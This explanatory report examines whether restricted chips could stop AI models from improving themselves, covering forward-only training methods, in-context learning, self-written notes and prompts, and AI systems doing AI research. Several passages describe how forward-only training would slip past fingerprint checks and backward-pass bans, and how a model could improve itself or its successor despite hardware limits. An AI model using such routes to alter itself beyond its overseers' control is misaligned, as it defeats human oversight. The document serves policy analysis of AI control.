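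The program needs the same random direction for both nudges and for the update, and storing it would take as much memory as the model. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (Malladi, Gao and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called MeZO that stores only a short number called a seed. A random number generator always produces the same sequence from the same seed, so the program can regenerate the direction whenever it needs it. Training then takes about as much memory as inference.

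*Gradients without Backpropagation* (2022) describes a related method that computes the slope exactly in a single forward evaluation. As the layer computes its output, it also computes how fast the output changes along (1, 1), which is 2 + 1 = 3. Multiplying this by −1, the slope of the loss with respect to the output, gives −3 again. The method removes the error from subtracting two similar losses, but not the noise from choosing a random direction.

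### Why more weights mean more noise

Each pair of runs measures one slope, but the gradient of a model with 8 billion weights has 8 billion entries. Malladi and colleagues show that if a program averages the estimates from n directions in a model with d weights, the squared length of the result is on average (d + n − 1)/n times that of the true gradient. With one direction, this factor is 2 for the two-weight layer and 8 billion for the model with 8 billion weights, where almost all of the estimate is noise. The standard theory then requires steps 8 billion times smaller, which would make the method as impractical as nudging each weight in turn.

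Fine-tuning large models is much faster than that. Malladi and colleagues argue that the loss curves strongly in only a few directions, so most of the noise moves the weights in ways that hardly matter. Suppose the two-weight layer had a thousand more weights whose inputs were all 0. A random nudge would change them too, and their thousand entries in the estimated gradient would be wrong, but the output on this example would not depend on those weights. If the nudge to the first two weights was still (1, 1), the slope would still be −3 and the step would still bring the output to 0.9.

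If the effective rank is small, the slowdown depends on it and not on the number of weights. The effective rank is the total curvature in all directions divided by the curvature in the steepest one. Malladi and colleagues could not measure it for a large language model because that would take too much computation, but they cite earlier work in which adjusting fewer than 200 numbers was enough for fine-tuning. Their argument also assumes that the model has already learned something close to the new task. In their experiments, MeZO worked only when a prompt presented the task in a form similar to the text the model had learned to predict.

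Ma, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute*, explain the success of fine-tuning differently, pointing out that it can be confined to an adapter, which has far fewer weights to adjust. In a model with 355 million weights, they compared the estimate with the true gradient on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The expected value is about √(2/(πd)), where d is the number of weights being trained, or 0.00004 for the whole model and 0.0009 for an adapter with 790,000 weights. But Malladi and colleagues found that training an adapter was not much faster than training all the weights. This favours Malladi and colleagues' explanation and means that a poor match with the true gradient doesn't by itself show that training will fail.

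### Fine-tuning

The main MeZO experiments fine-tuned OPT-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, on 1,000 examples of each of 11 language tasks. MeZO took 20,000 steps of two forward passes each. Ordinary fine-tuning with Adam took 625 steps but used 12 times as much memory. On seven tasks, the best version of MeZO came within one percentage point of Adam or beat it. On SQuAD, which tests answering questions about a passage, it raised the model's score from 46.2 to 84.7, while Adam raised it to 84.9. On the other four tasks, MeZO was 3 to 14 points behind.

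Assuming both methods used batches of the same size and an Adam step takes as much arithmetic as three forward passes, MeZO did about 21 times as much arithmetic as Adam. Even so, for a model with 30 billion weights, the whole MeZO run took half as many GPU-hours, because each step was 7.7 times as fast and used an eighth as many GPUs. Malladi and colleagues caution that this advantage depends on the software. Their version of backpropagation did not use some common ways of saving memory, such as recomputing activations.

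Later researchers have made the method more efficient. Malladi and colleagues found that one direction per step gave the best results for a given amount of computation. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, however, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) report better results with less computation from many directions and fewer steps. They put the memory needed to train OPT-30B at about 600 GB with Adam and 60 GB with forward passes alone. In *QuZO*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with low-precision (4-bit or 8-bit) forward passes and got results comparable to MeZO's.

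Evolution strategies apply the same idea to many nudged copies. A program scores each copy, multiplies its nudge by its score, and moves the original weights by the average. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) claim the first successful use of this method to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of weights. They beat a standard reinforcement learning method on a number puzzle and, according to a later paper by Sarkar and others, used only about a hundred different nudges per update.

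*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original can keep improving even when every copy is worse. The two-weight layer can do this too. After the first step, its weights were (0.8, −0.7) and its loss was 0.005. With a large nudge of 0.5 in the direction (1, 1), the two copies have much higher losses of 0.98 and 1.28. The difference between these losses still gives a slope of −0.3, and a step of size 0.1 moves the output from 0.9 to 0.99.

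Running thousands of different copies is slow if each needs its own full set of weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, avoid this with EGGROLL, which builds each nudge from two thin tables, like a LoRA adapter. For a square layer with 4,096 rows, the narrowest nudge needs 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The chip multiplies the shared weights by the inputs for the whole population in one large product, then adds a small correction for each copy. This runs at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference. The average of many thin nudges can still change a layer in every direction. A formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) implies that thin nudges add about 0.1% to the noise for a layer of this size.

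Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several answers to each question and backpropagation makes the better ones more likely. They tested both methods on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Both methods had the same hardware and time on Countdown.

| Experiment | Model | Task | Forward-only work | Memory | Result |
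|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malladi and colleagues | OPT, 13 billion weights | 11 language tasks | 40,000 batches | A twelfth of Adam's | Close to Adam or better on 7 tasks |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | Countdown | About 630,000 answers (GRPO: 59,000) | One GPU for each method | 35%, against 23% for GRPO |
| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 7 billion | GSM8K | About 2.1 million answers (GRPO: 87,000) | Eight GPUs | Better than GRPO |
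| Sarkar and colleagues | RWKV-7, 14 billion | AIME 2024, a mathematics competition | 12 hours on 32 GPUs | Too little for GRPO with Adam | Rose from 13% to 30% |

EGGROLL beat GRPO by producing far more answers in the same time, because it could use the memory GRPO needs for training to run more copies of the model. RWKV models suit EGGROLL because they don't keep a cache that grows with the text. On Qwen models, which do keep such a cache, EGGROLL did about as well as GRPO.

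Forward-only fine-tuning can also make a model worse at other tasks. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found that models trained with evolution strategies lost much of their earlier ability. The updates changed far more of the weights than GRPO's did and were orders of magnitude larger overall. This may happen because, as in the example with a thousand idle weights, random changes that do no harm on one task can matter on another where those weights' inputs are not 0. Someone who wanted a generally better model would have to prevent this loss.

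### Pre-training

Pre-training, the first long run that turns random weights into a language model, is much harder for these methods. Ma and colleagues trained a model with 355 million weights from scratch, using one random direction per step as in MeZO. Its loss stalled near 8.5, while ordinary training with a variant of Adam brought the loss below 3.0 in the same number of steps. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens such models use would give a loss of about 10.8. The forward-only run made almost no progress after the first few thousand steps, so training longer would not have helped.

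Larger populations of nudged copies work better. Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch on a single GPU, using up to 1,048,576 copies per update. All its weights were 8-bit integers, and it had no separate activation functions because clipping numbers too large for 8 bits served the same purpose. The model reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text (a blind guess would score 8). A model of similar dimensions trained by backpropagation in 32-bit arithmetic scored 3.58. A population of two, which is close to MeZO, did much worse.

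The largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation, but that ratio doesn't apply to forward-only training in general. Both models saw the same amount of data at each step, and a smaller population might have matched 3.58 with fewer GPU-hours. But the backpropagation model was of a different type and used plain gradient descent, which usually trains language models worse than Adam. A well-tuned backpropagation model would probably have made the ratio higher.

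The ratio may also grow with the model. *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining through Model Sharding* (Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré, 2026) points out that the number of directions must grow in proportion to the number of weights to keep the noise at a fixed level. The computation for each forward pass grows in the same proportion, so the computation per step grows with the square of the model's size. Going from 8 million weights to 8 billion would multiply it by a million, while an ordinary training step would need only a thousand times as much. A ratio of 10 for the small model would therefore become 10,000 for the large one. That may be too pessimistic, because fine-tuning succeeds with very noisy estimates, but nobody has shown that pre-training a large model can.

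Chaubard and colleagues try to avoid this growth by splitting the model into parts that train separately, each on its own share of the text, so that nudges to one part add no noise to the others. A two-part model with 8.44 million weights reached 2.54 bits per byte after 150 GPU-hours. Undivided models reached 2.89 to 3.04 with random nudges and 3.19 with the paper's version of EGGROLL. All of these methods are forward-only, and the models are about a thousandth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. The parts can't learn from each other's text.

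An earlier paper, *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization* (Chaubard and Kochenderfer, 2025), makes the much stronger claim that forward-only training converged as fast as backpropagation, or up to 19 times faster, on recurrent networks, which read text one piece at a time. However, each step needed more forward passes, so faster convergence does not necessarily mean less computation. The result also does not show that the method can produce a competitive language model.

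Forward-only chips could also help with pre-training on other hardware. Ma and colleagues propose that one machine compute the true gradient while others use forward passes to estimate the curvature, which the first machine uses to set how far each weight moves. A model with 770 million weights reached the same loss in 3.9 hours instead of 7.5. The best speed-up was 2.2 times, above the limit of 1.5 times calculated earlier for inference chips that only take over the forward pass. But it required 1,024 extra forward passes at every step, and Ma and colleagues simulated the helper machines on the training hardware. The helpers would also need a fresh copy of the weights at every step, so the method would not work over slow links.

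### Training each layer on its own

The forward-forward algorithm, proposed by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, trains a network with two forward passes. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes one pass on good data, such as an image with the right label, and one on bad data, such as the same image with a wrong label. Each layer adjusts its weights to raise its own score, called goodness, on good data and lower it on bad data. No error signal travels between layers. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) says this amounts to training a series of networks with one hidden layer each.

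The forward-forward algorithm requires more of a chip than random nudges do. If goodness is the square of a layer's output, for example, calculating a weight's change requires multiplying that output by the layer's input. Both change from one training example to the next, so the fixed multipliers in a hardwired chip could not do this step. A chip whose data can flow in only one direction could still use the algorithm. The evidence that forward-only methods can train large language models comes from random nudges, not from forward-forward.

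### What forward-only training still needs

A program that trains with random nudges needs somewhere to write the changes, so it cannot work on a chip with fixed weights and no adapter memory. HC1 does have adapter memory, and MeZO worked about as well on adapters as on whole models. If each forward pass covers 16 examples of 400 tokens, the 40,000 passes in the OPT-13B experiments would process 256 million tokens, which would take HC1 about four hours at 17,000 tokens a second. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train on HC1 this way, but it would not require a second copy of the model on another machine.

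The program also needs a score for each run. This is usually the loss, which it can calculate from the probabilities the model gives to each token. Hiding those probabilities would make training harder but wouldn't stop it, because the program can grade the finished answers instead. When Malladi and colleagues trained on SQuAD's own score, the model reached 78.5, compared with 84.7 when they used the loss. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answers.

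Finally, this kind of training needs many forward passes, which inference chips are designed to run. Separate machines can share the work with hardly any communication. If each machine has the others' seeds, it can regenerate their random nudges to the weights, so each has to send only its score. A million 4-byte scores take up 4 MB, compared with 16 GB for one gradient of an 8-billion-weight model, so slow links between chips would barely hinder the training. Weight locks that slow the backward pass wouldn't hinder it either, but locks that raise the curvature would still force it to take small steps.

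The fingerprint check described earlier would detect forward-only training if it also covered adapters, but a rule that only forbids backward passes would not cover it. Forward-only training would look much like inference to an inspector who sees only the arithmetic.

### The comparison that is missing

Experiments show that blocking backpropagation does not prevent fine-tuning. For pre-training, it is unknown how much more compute a model of useful size would need without backpropagation. If it needed 180 times as much, as in the experiment with the integer model, a run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations could produce only what ordinary training achieves with about 5.6 × 10^21, which is below the level at which the treaty requires supervision. If it needed 3 times as much, the loss of backpropagation would hardly matter to a company or a state.

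Researchers could settle the question by pre-training a competitive language model with at least a billion weights, starting from random weights and using only forward passes. They would also have to train a second model to the same loss with a well-tuned version of Adam, then report the ratio of total operations, including those for all the nudged copies. Repeating the comparison at several model sizes would show whether the ratio grows with size, as the theory of random nudges predicts.

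## Can a model improve itself when its own chip cannot train?

Suppose a chip blocks forward-only training as well as backpropagation, so that no program running on it can change the model's weights. The model could still get better at a task by writing down what it learns and reading its notes the next time. It could also help train a new version of itself on another machine.

### The links in self-training

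A model that trains itself repeats a cycle of five steps. A typical example is GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Sarkar and colleagues compared with EGGROLL. *SLEA-RL* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, gives the formulas for GRPO.

1. The model generates several answers to one question, say four.
2. A program scores them. If only the first answer is right, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
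3. The program computes an update. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 0.433. The right answer therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Backpropagation then works out how to change the weights so that the first answer becomes more likely and the others less likely.
4. The program writes the new weights to memory.
5. The operator deploys the new weights on the machines that run the model, and the cycle starts again.

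| Link | Inference-only chip | Chip with its weights in the wiring | Chip that accepts only approved programs and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate answers or data | Works | Works | Works |
| Score them | Works | Works | Works |
| Compute the update | Blocked or very slow | Blocked for the wired weights | Blocked |
| Write the new weights | Works | Blocked | Blocked |
| Deploy them | Works | Needs a new chip | Needs approval |

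An inference-only chip blocks only one step of self-improvement, because it will still run whatever weights someone loads. Wiring the weights into the chip blocks three steps, although any adapters the chip accepts can still be changed. None of the three chips blocks the first two steps, writing answers and judging them, because both are ordinary uses of a language model.

### Training steps inside a prompt

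In-context learning needs none of the last three links, because the model learns from examples in the prompt without changing its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attention layer can have the same effect as a step of training on those examples, which may explain how in-context learning works.

In the two-weight layer, for example, one training step on the input (2, 1), with the right answer 1, changed the weights from (0.5, −1) to (0.7, −0.9). For a new input of (1, 1), the old weights give −0.5 and the new ones −0.2, so training raised the output by 0.3.

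Attention can produce the same 0.3 without changing any weights. It uses the old input (2, 1) as the key and the new input (1, 1) as the query. The value is the step size times the error (how far the old output fell short), which is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. The dot product of the key and query is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and 3 × 0.1 = 0.3. The results match because only the order of multiplication differs. Training multiplies the error by the old input first and by the new input later, while attention multiplies the two inputs first.

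When the prompt contains several examples, the layer adds up their contributions, as a training step adds up the gradients of a batch. A second attention layer can carry out a second step. The construction uses simplified attention that does not convert scores into shares.

Von Oswald and colleagues also tested whether a network would learn this solution through training. They trained a single simplified attention layer on a stream of random problems, each with ten examples that had ten input numbers apiece. On new problems, the trained layer had the same error as one step of gradient descent and made almost the same predictions. Models with more layers did better than plain gradient descent because they learned to correct for curvature. The construction needs each token to contain both an input and its right answer. Ordinary text does not provide this, but the trained models learned to join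 the two in an earlier layer.

These were small networks solving regression problems, a very different task from a language model reading prose. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their results to explain only part of in-context learning. They mention other mechanisms, such as finding an earlier occurrence of the current text and copying what came next. Researchers have not settled whether large language models learn from prompts by something like gradient descent.

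The construction does show that a forward pass can substitute for a training step. A designer could prevent this only by removing attention, which would leave the chip unable to run most language models. A fingerprint check would not detect this, because the weights in memory never change. But the improvement lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt.

### Weights that change while the model runs

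Some architectures make it hard to say whether a model is training. In the example, attention stored the key (2, 1) and the value 0.1 separately. A program could instead multiply them immediately and add the result, (0.2, 0.1), to a running table. Multiplying that table by the new input (1, 1) gives 0.3 again. The table equals the change that training would have made to the weights.

In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber described networks with slow weights, which change only in training, and fast weights, which change with every input. Von Oswald and colleagues build on a later proof that simplified attention is equivalent to fast weights. Recurrent language models keep a summary of the text in a form similar to fast weights, instead of a cache that grows with the text.

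If training means changing a model's weights so that it does better, a model with fast weights trains whenever it reads something, unless the fast weights count as part of the cache, in which case it never trains, however much it learns. This choice could matter a great deal, because a full table of fast weights for a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has as many numbers as the layer itself, though practical designs usually use smaller tables.

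A regulator could avoid arguing about the name by limiting how much rewritable memory a model may use and requiring the machine to erase it after each conversation. On a fixed-weight chip, the limit would have to cover both the cache and adapter memory. Users also want an assistant that remembers them, which the erasure rule would prevent.

### Notes and better prompts

Text can outlast a conversation if someone stores it. *Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) adapts GRPO to a model with frozen weights. As in GRPO, the model writes a group of answers and a scorer rates each one. The model then compares the good answers with the bad ones and writes a note on what made the difference. This note replaces the numbers that GRPO would compute from the scores for backpropagation. For example, if three of four answers added minutes to hours, the model might write a note to convert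 the units first. The program adds these notes to later prompts and revises them as it goes through more problems. The paper reports better performance from very few training examples.

*GEPA* (2025) describes a method that rewrites the prompt itself:

1. The model attempts some tasks, and the program records its reasoning, its use of tools and the results.
2. The model reads these records and diagnoses what went wrong.
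3. It proposes a new prompt, which the program tests.
4. The program keeps prompts with different strengths and combines their lessons.

In the last step, the program keeps every prompt unless another prompt beats it on every task. It can therefore keep a prompt that does well only at geometry along with one that has a higher average score, and a later prompt can combine the useful instructions from both.

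*GEPA* learned much faster than GRPO, which had 24,000 attempts to learn from, and finished with a substantially higher score. It also did over 10% better than MIPROv2, the leading method for improving prompts automatically. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, its accuracy was 12% higher than MIPROv2's.

So improving a frozen model's prompt can sometimes help more than training the model. One likely reason is that GRPO gets only a single score for each attempt, while a written diagnosis can explain the mistake. But the comparison covers particular tasks and a fixed number of attempts, and GRPO might have caught up with more attempts. It does not show that prompts can replace training in general.

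Prompts have a limited size. Llama 3.1 8B accepts about 128,000 tokens at a time, whereas Meta trained it on some 15 trillion. Long prompts also take a lot of memory. Each token adds about 131 KB to the model's cache, so 100,000 tokens of notes would take 13 GB, nearly as much as the 16 GB of weights. Somala, in *Ban the H20*, an article on American export controls, points out that the model has to read the whole cache for every token it produces, which slows it down.

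Notes also need storage outside the model. An operator can read them, test them, or erase them at the end of each day more easily than a change spread over billions of weights. But notes are also easy to copy. A few pages of useful instructions take up several kilobytes, so they could be sent to every copy of the model even over the slow links described earlier, and every copy could start using them at once.

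The most important limit is what the frozen model can already do. If all four answers in the GRPO example were wrong, every score would equal the average, and the answers would give GRPO no training signal. A model that compared the four answers in words would also have no correct answer to learn from. Notes can prompt a model to use a method it already has, or supply a fact, but they are a poor substitute for practice when a model needs a new skill. A bigger model, or longer training on new material, can add skills that the old model lacked, but both require new weights.

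### A model that writes its own training data

*Self-Adapting Language Models* shows how much self-training can depend on the links that a restricted chip removes. In its method, SEAL, a model turns a passage into training text, which the paper calls a self-edit. It learns to write useful self-edits by trial and error:

1. The model writes several candidate self-edits for a passage.
2. For each candidate, the program trains a copy of the model on the text.
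3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program trains the original model to write more self-edits like the ones that worked best.

After this process, training on self-edits raised the share of correct answers from 33.5% to 47.0%. It also worked better than training on text written by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. But the questions tested whether the model could remember a passage, and a frozen model could answer many of them by reading the passage in its prompt. SEAL therefore mostly improves what the model retains, and retention is a weakness of prompts.

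The second and fourth steps both change weights. A round with 50 passages and five candidates for each would need 250 short training runs to find out which candidates were good. On a chip that cannot train, the model could write the self-edits but would need another machine to test them.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up to SEAL, defines a self-edit more broadly, as any procedure that a system writes to change itself so that its next version does better at a task. The procedure could generate data for training new weights. It could also change how the model is run or improve the software around it, neither of which would need training. Both SEAL and the follow-up use a much narrower version, in which the model chooses only the training text and settings such as the step size.

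### How much of reinforcement learning is inference

A chip that cannot train could still do a large share of the work in reinforcement learning by generating the answers. Counting only operations, generation is about a quarter of the work if the program trains once on every token, because training on a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it.

Generation's share of chip time is much larger, because chips spend most of their time fetching data when they generate text. Somala estimates that GPUs use only about 10% of their arithmetic capacity in generation, compared with 30 to 50% in training. At those rates, generation would take 50 to 63% of the chip time. If the program trained on only a quarter of the answers and discarded the rest, generation would take 80 to 87%.

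These are rough calculations, not measurements of a real training run. Long answers raise the share of chip time spent writing answers, and serving many conversations on one chip lowers it. *SLEA-RL* notes that a modern inference program can write a group of answers in about the time it takes to write one. Still, a rule that counts only the computation in the updates could miss more than half of the chip time spent improving a model.

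The machines that generate answers also need new weights after each update. GRPO can correct for small differences between the model that generated an answer and the model being trained, but it limits the correction, so answers from an outdated copy are less useful. An inference-only chip would accept the new weights, but sending the 16 GB of an 8-billion-weight model over a 125 KB/s link would take about 36 hours. A chip that checks fingerprints would reject the new weights, and a fixed-weight chip could not load them.

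The original chip doesn't need to accept new weights if they run on different hardware. Somala describes a cycle in which a reasoning model writes high-quality training data, developers use the data to improve a base model, and the improved model becomes a better reasoning model that writes better data. The first model's weights could stay unchanged in mask ROM while its successor became more capable.

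### AI systems that do AI research

An AI system can also help people design its successor. On 17 September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an estimate of how much of its research Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. In over 90% of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of the task under close direction, but it does none of the work without people.

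According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did these tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated how automated they were. This method is a reason for caution, because Claude was judging its own contribution. Even if the ratings are right, Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without producing a quarter of the progress, because some tasks matter far more than others.

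METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the effect of AI use on progress in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It had access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks. Its main estimate, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), is that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. On the simplest reading, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as in the earlier period.

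METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain, and outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The underlying index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that METR is confident faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Claude mainly assisted human researchers.

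On 10 November, Anthropic went further, saying in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic based this on what it expects from future models, not on observations of current ones. According to a document published a day earlier, Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold.

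Running Claude on inference-only chips would hardly affect this kind of improvement. Claude reads results, plans experiments and writes code through inference, and the experiments can run on Anthropic's ordinary training hardware. Somala notes that automated research needs both inference for the AI researchers and training for the experiments they propose.

A restriction on all chips would have a much larger effect. AI researchers could still analyse old results and write new training code, but they could test their ideas only on whatever training hardware remained. Some useful experiments are small, though. The draft treaty permits training runs below 10^22 operations without supervision, and a better method found at that scale might work at a larger one. If AI research increased the yearly gain in training efficiency from threefold to ninefold, the hundredfold handicap discussed earlier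 would disappear in about two years instead of four.

### What separation still achieves

Supporters of restricted chips can reply that in all these cases something outside the model's own machine computes the update. SEAL needs a machine that can train, and Claude needs Anthropic's researchers and data centres. A model that can reach only its own restricted chip cannot change its weights, no matter what text it writes.

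This is an advantage over ordinary GPUs, on which a model could train a copy of itself without help. On a restricted chip, it would need someone else to provide a copy of its weights, a machine that can train, and permission to deploy the result. People could refuse any of these, and a refusal would hold even if the model had found flaws in the software on its own machine.

The reply is sound for a model acting alone, provided the separation is real. In an AI company it usually isn't. Mint reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. An agent whose job includes starting training runs has access to training, whatever chip it runs on. Whether a restricted chip is worthwhile therefore depends partly on the danger in question. It can help prevent a model from secretly altering itself, but it does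 little to stop a company from using its models to help improve them quickly.

Frozen weights also make a model easier to test, because people use the same weights that testers examined. Stored notes weaken this benefit, because a model may behave differently with a hundred pages of its own advice in the prompt. Testers would need to examine the notes too, and repeat their tests when the notes change.

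### What else needs control

Barnett and colleagues distinguish three capacities that governments may need: restricting training, post-training and inference. They include the last partly because uncontrolled AI research consists largely of inference. The table gives their readiness ratings for measures that bear on self-improvement, using the scale described earlier. The top rating, "high", means no technical hurdles remain.

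| What to control | Why it matters for self-improvement | Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the weights | Another machine could train them | Security for model weights | Medium |
| Copies of the weights | A stolen copy would be useless elsewhere | Models that run only on particular hardware | Low |
| Other machines | Any of them might be able to train | Monitoring or limits at data centres | High |
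| Other machines | Small training runs need little hardware | Limits on consumer computers | Low |
| Use of the model | Its output can become training data or code | Access only for selected users | High |
| Research | Better methods make every training run cheaper | Monitoring of researchers' computers and activities | Medium |
| Research | The model could do the research itself | Rules for the model against speeding up AI research | High |

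A measure with a high rating may still not work. Developers can easily write a rule that forbids a model from helping with AI research, but they also have to train the model to follow the rule and to recognise AI research that a user presents as ordinary programming. Limiting who may use a model has a similar weakness, because the selected users can still train another model on its answers.

Anthropic's figures give some idea of what supervising AI researchers involves. An automated monitor checks every action by its agents before they carry it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 20,000 that month. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. These figures cannot show how many harmful actions the monitors missed.

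The controls would be simpler for a model that only answers questions. Its operator could keep it on a restricted chip, give it no account on any machine that can train models, store its weights where it cannot read them, and erase its notes on a fixed schedule. Applying all of these controls to an AI research agent would take away the access that makes it useful.
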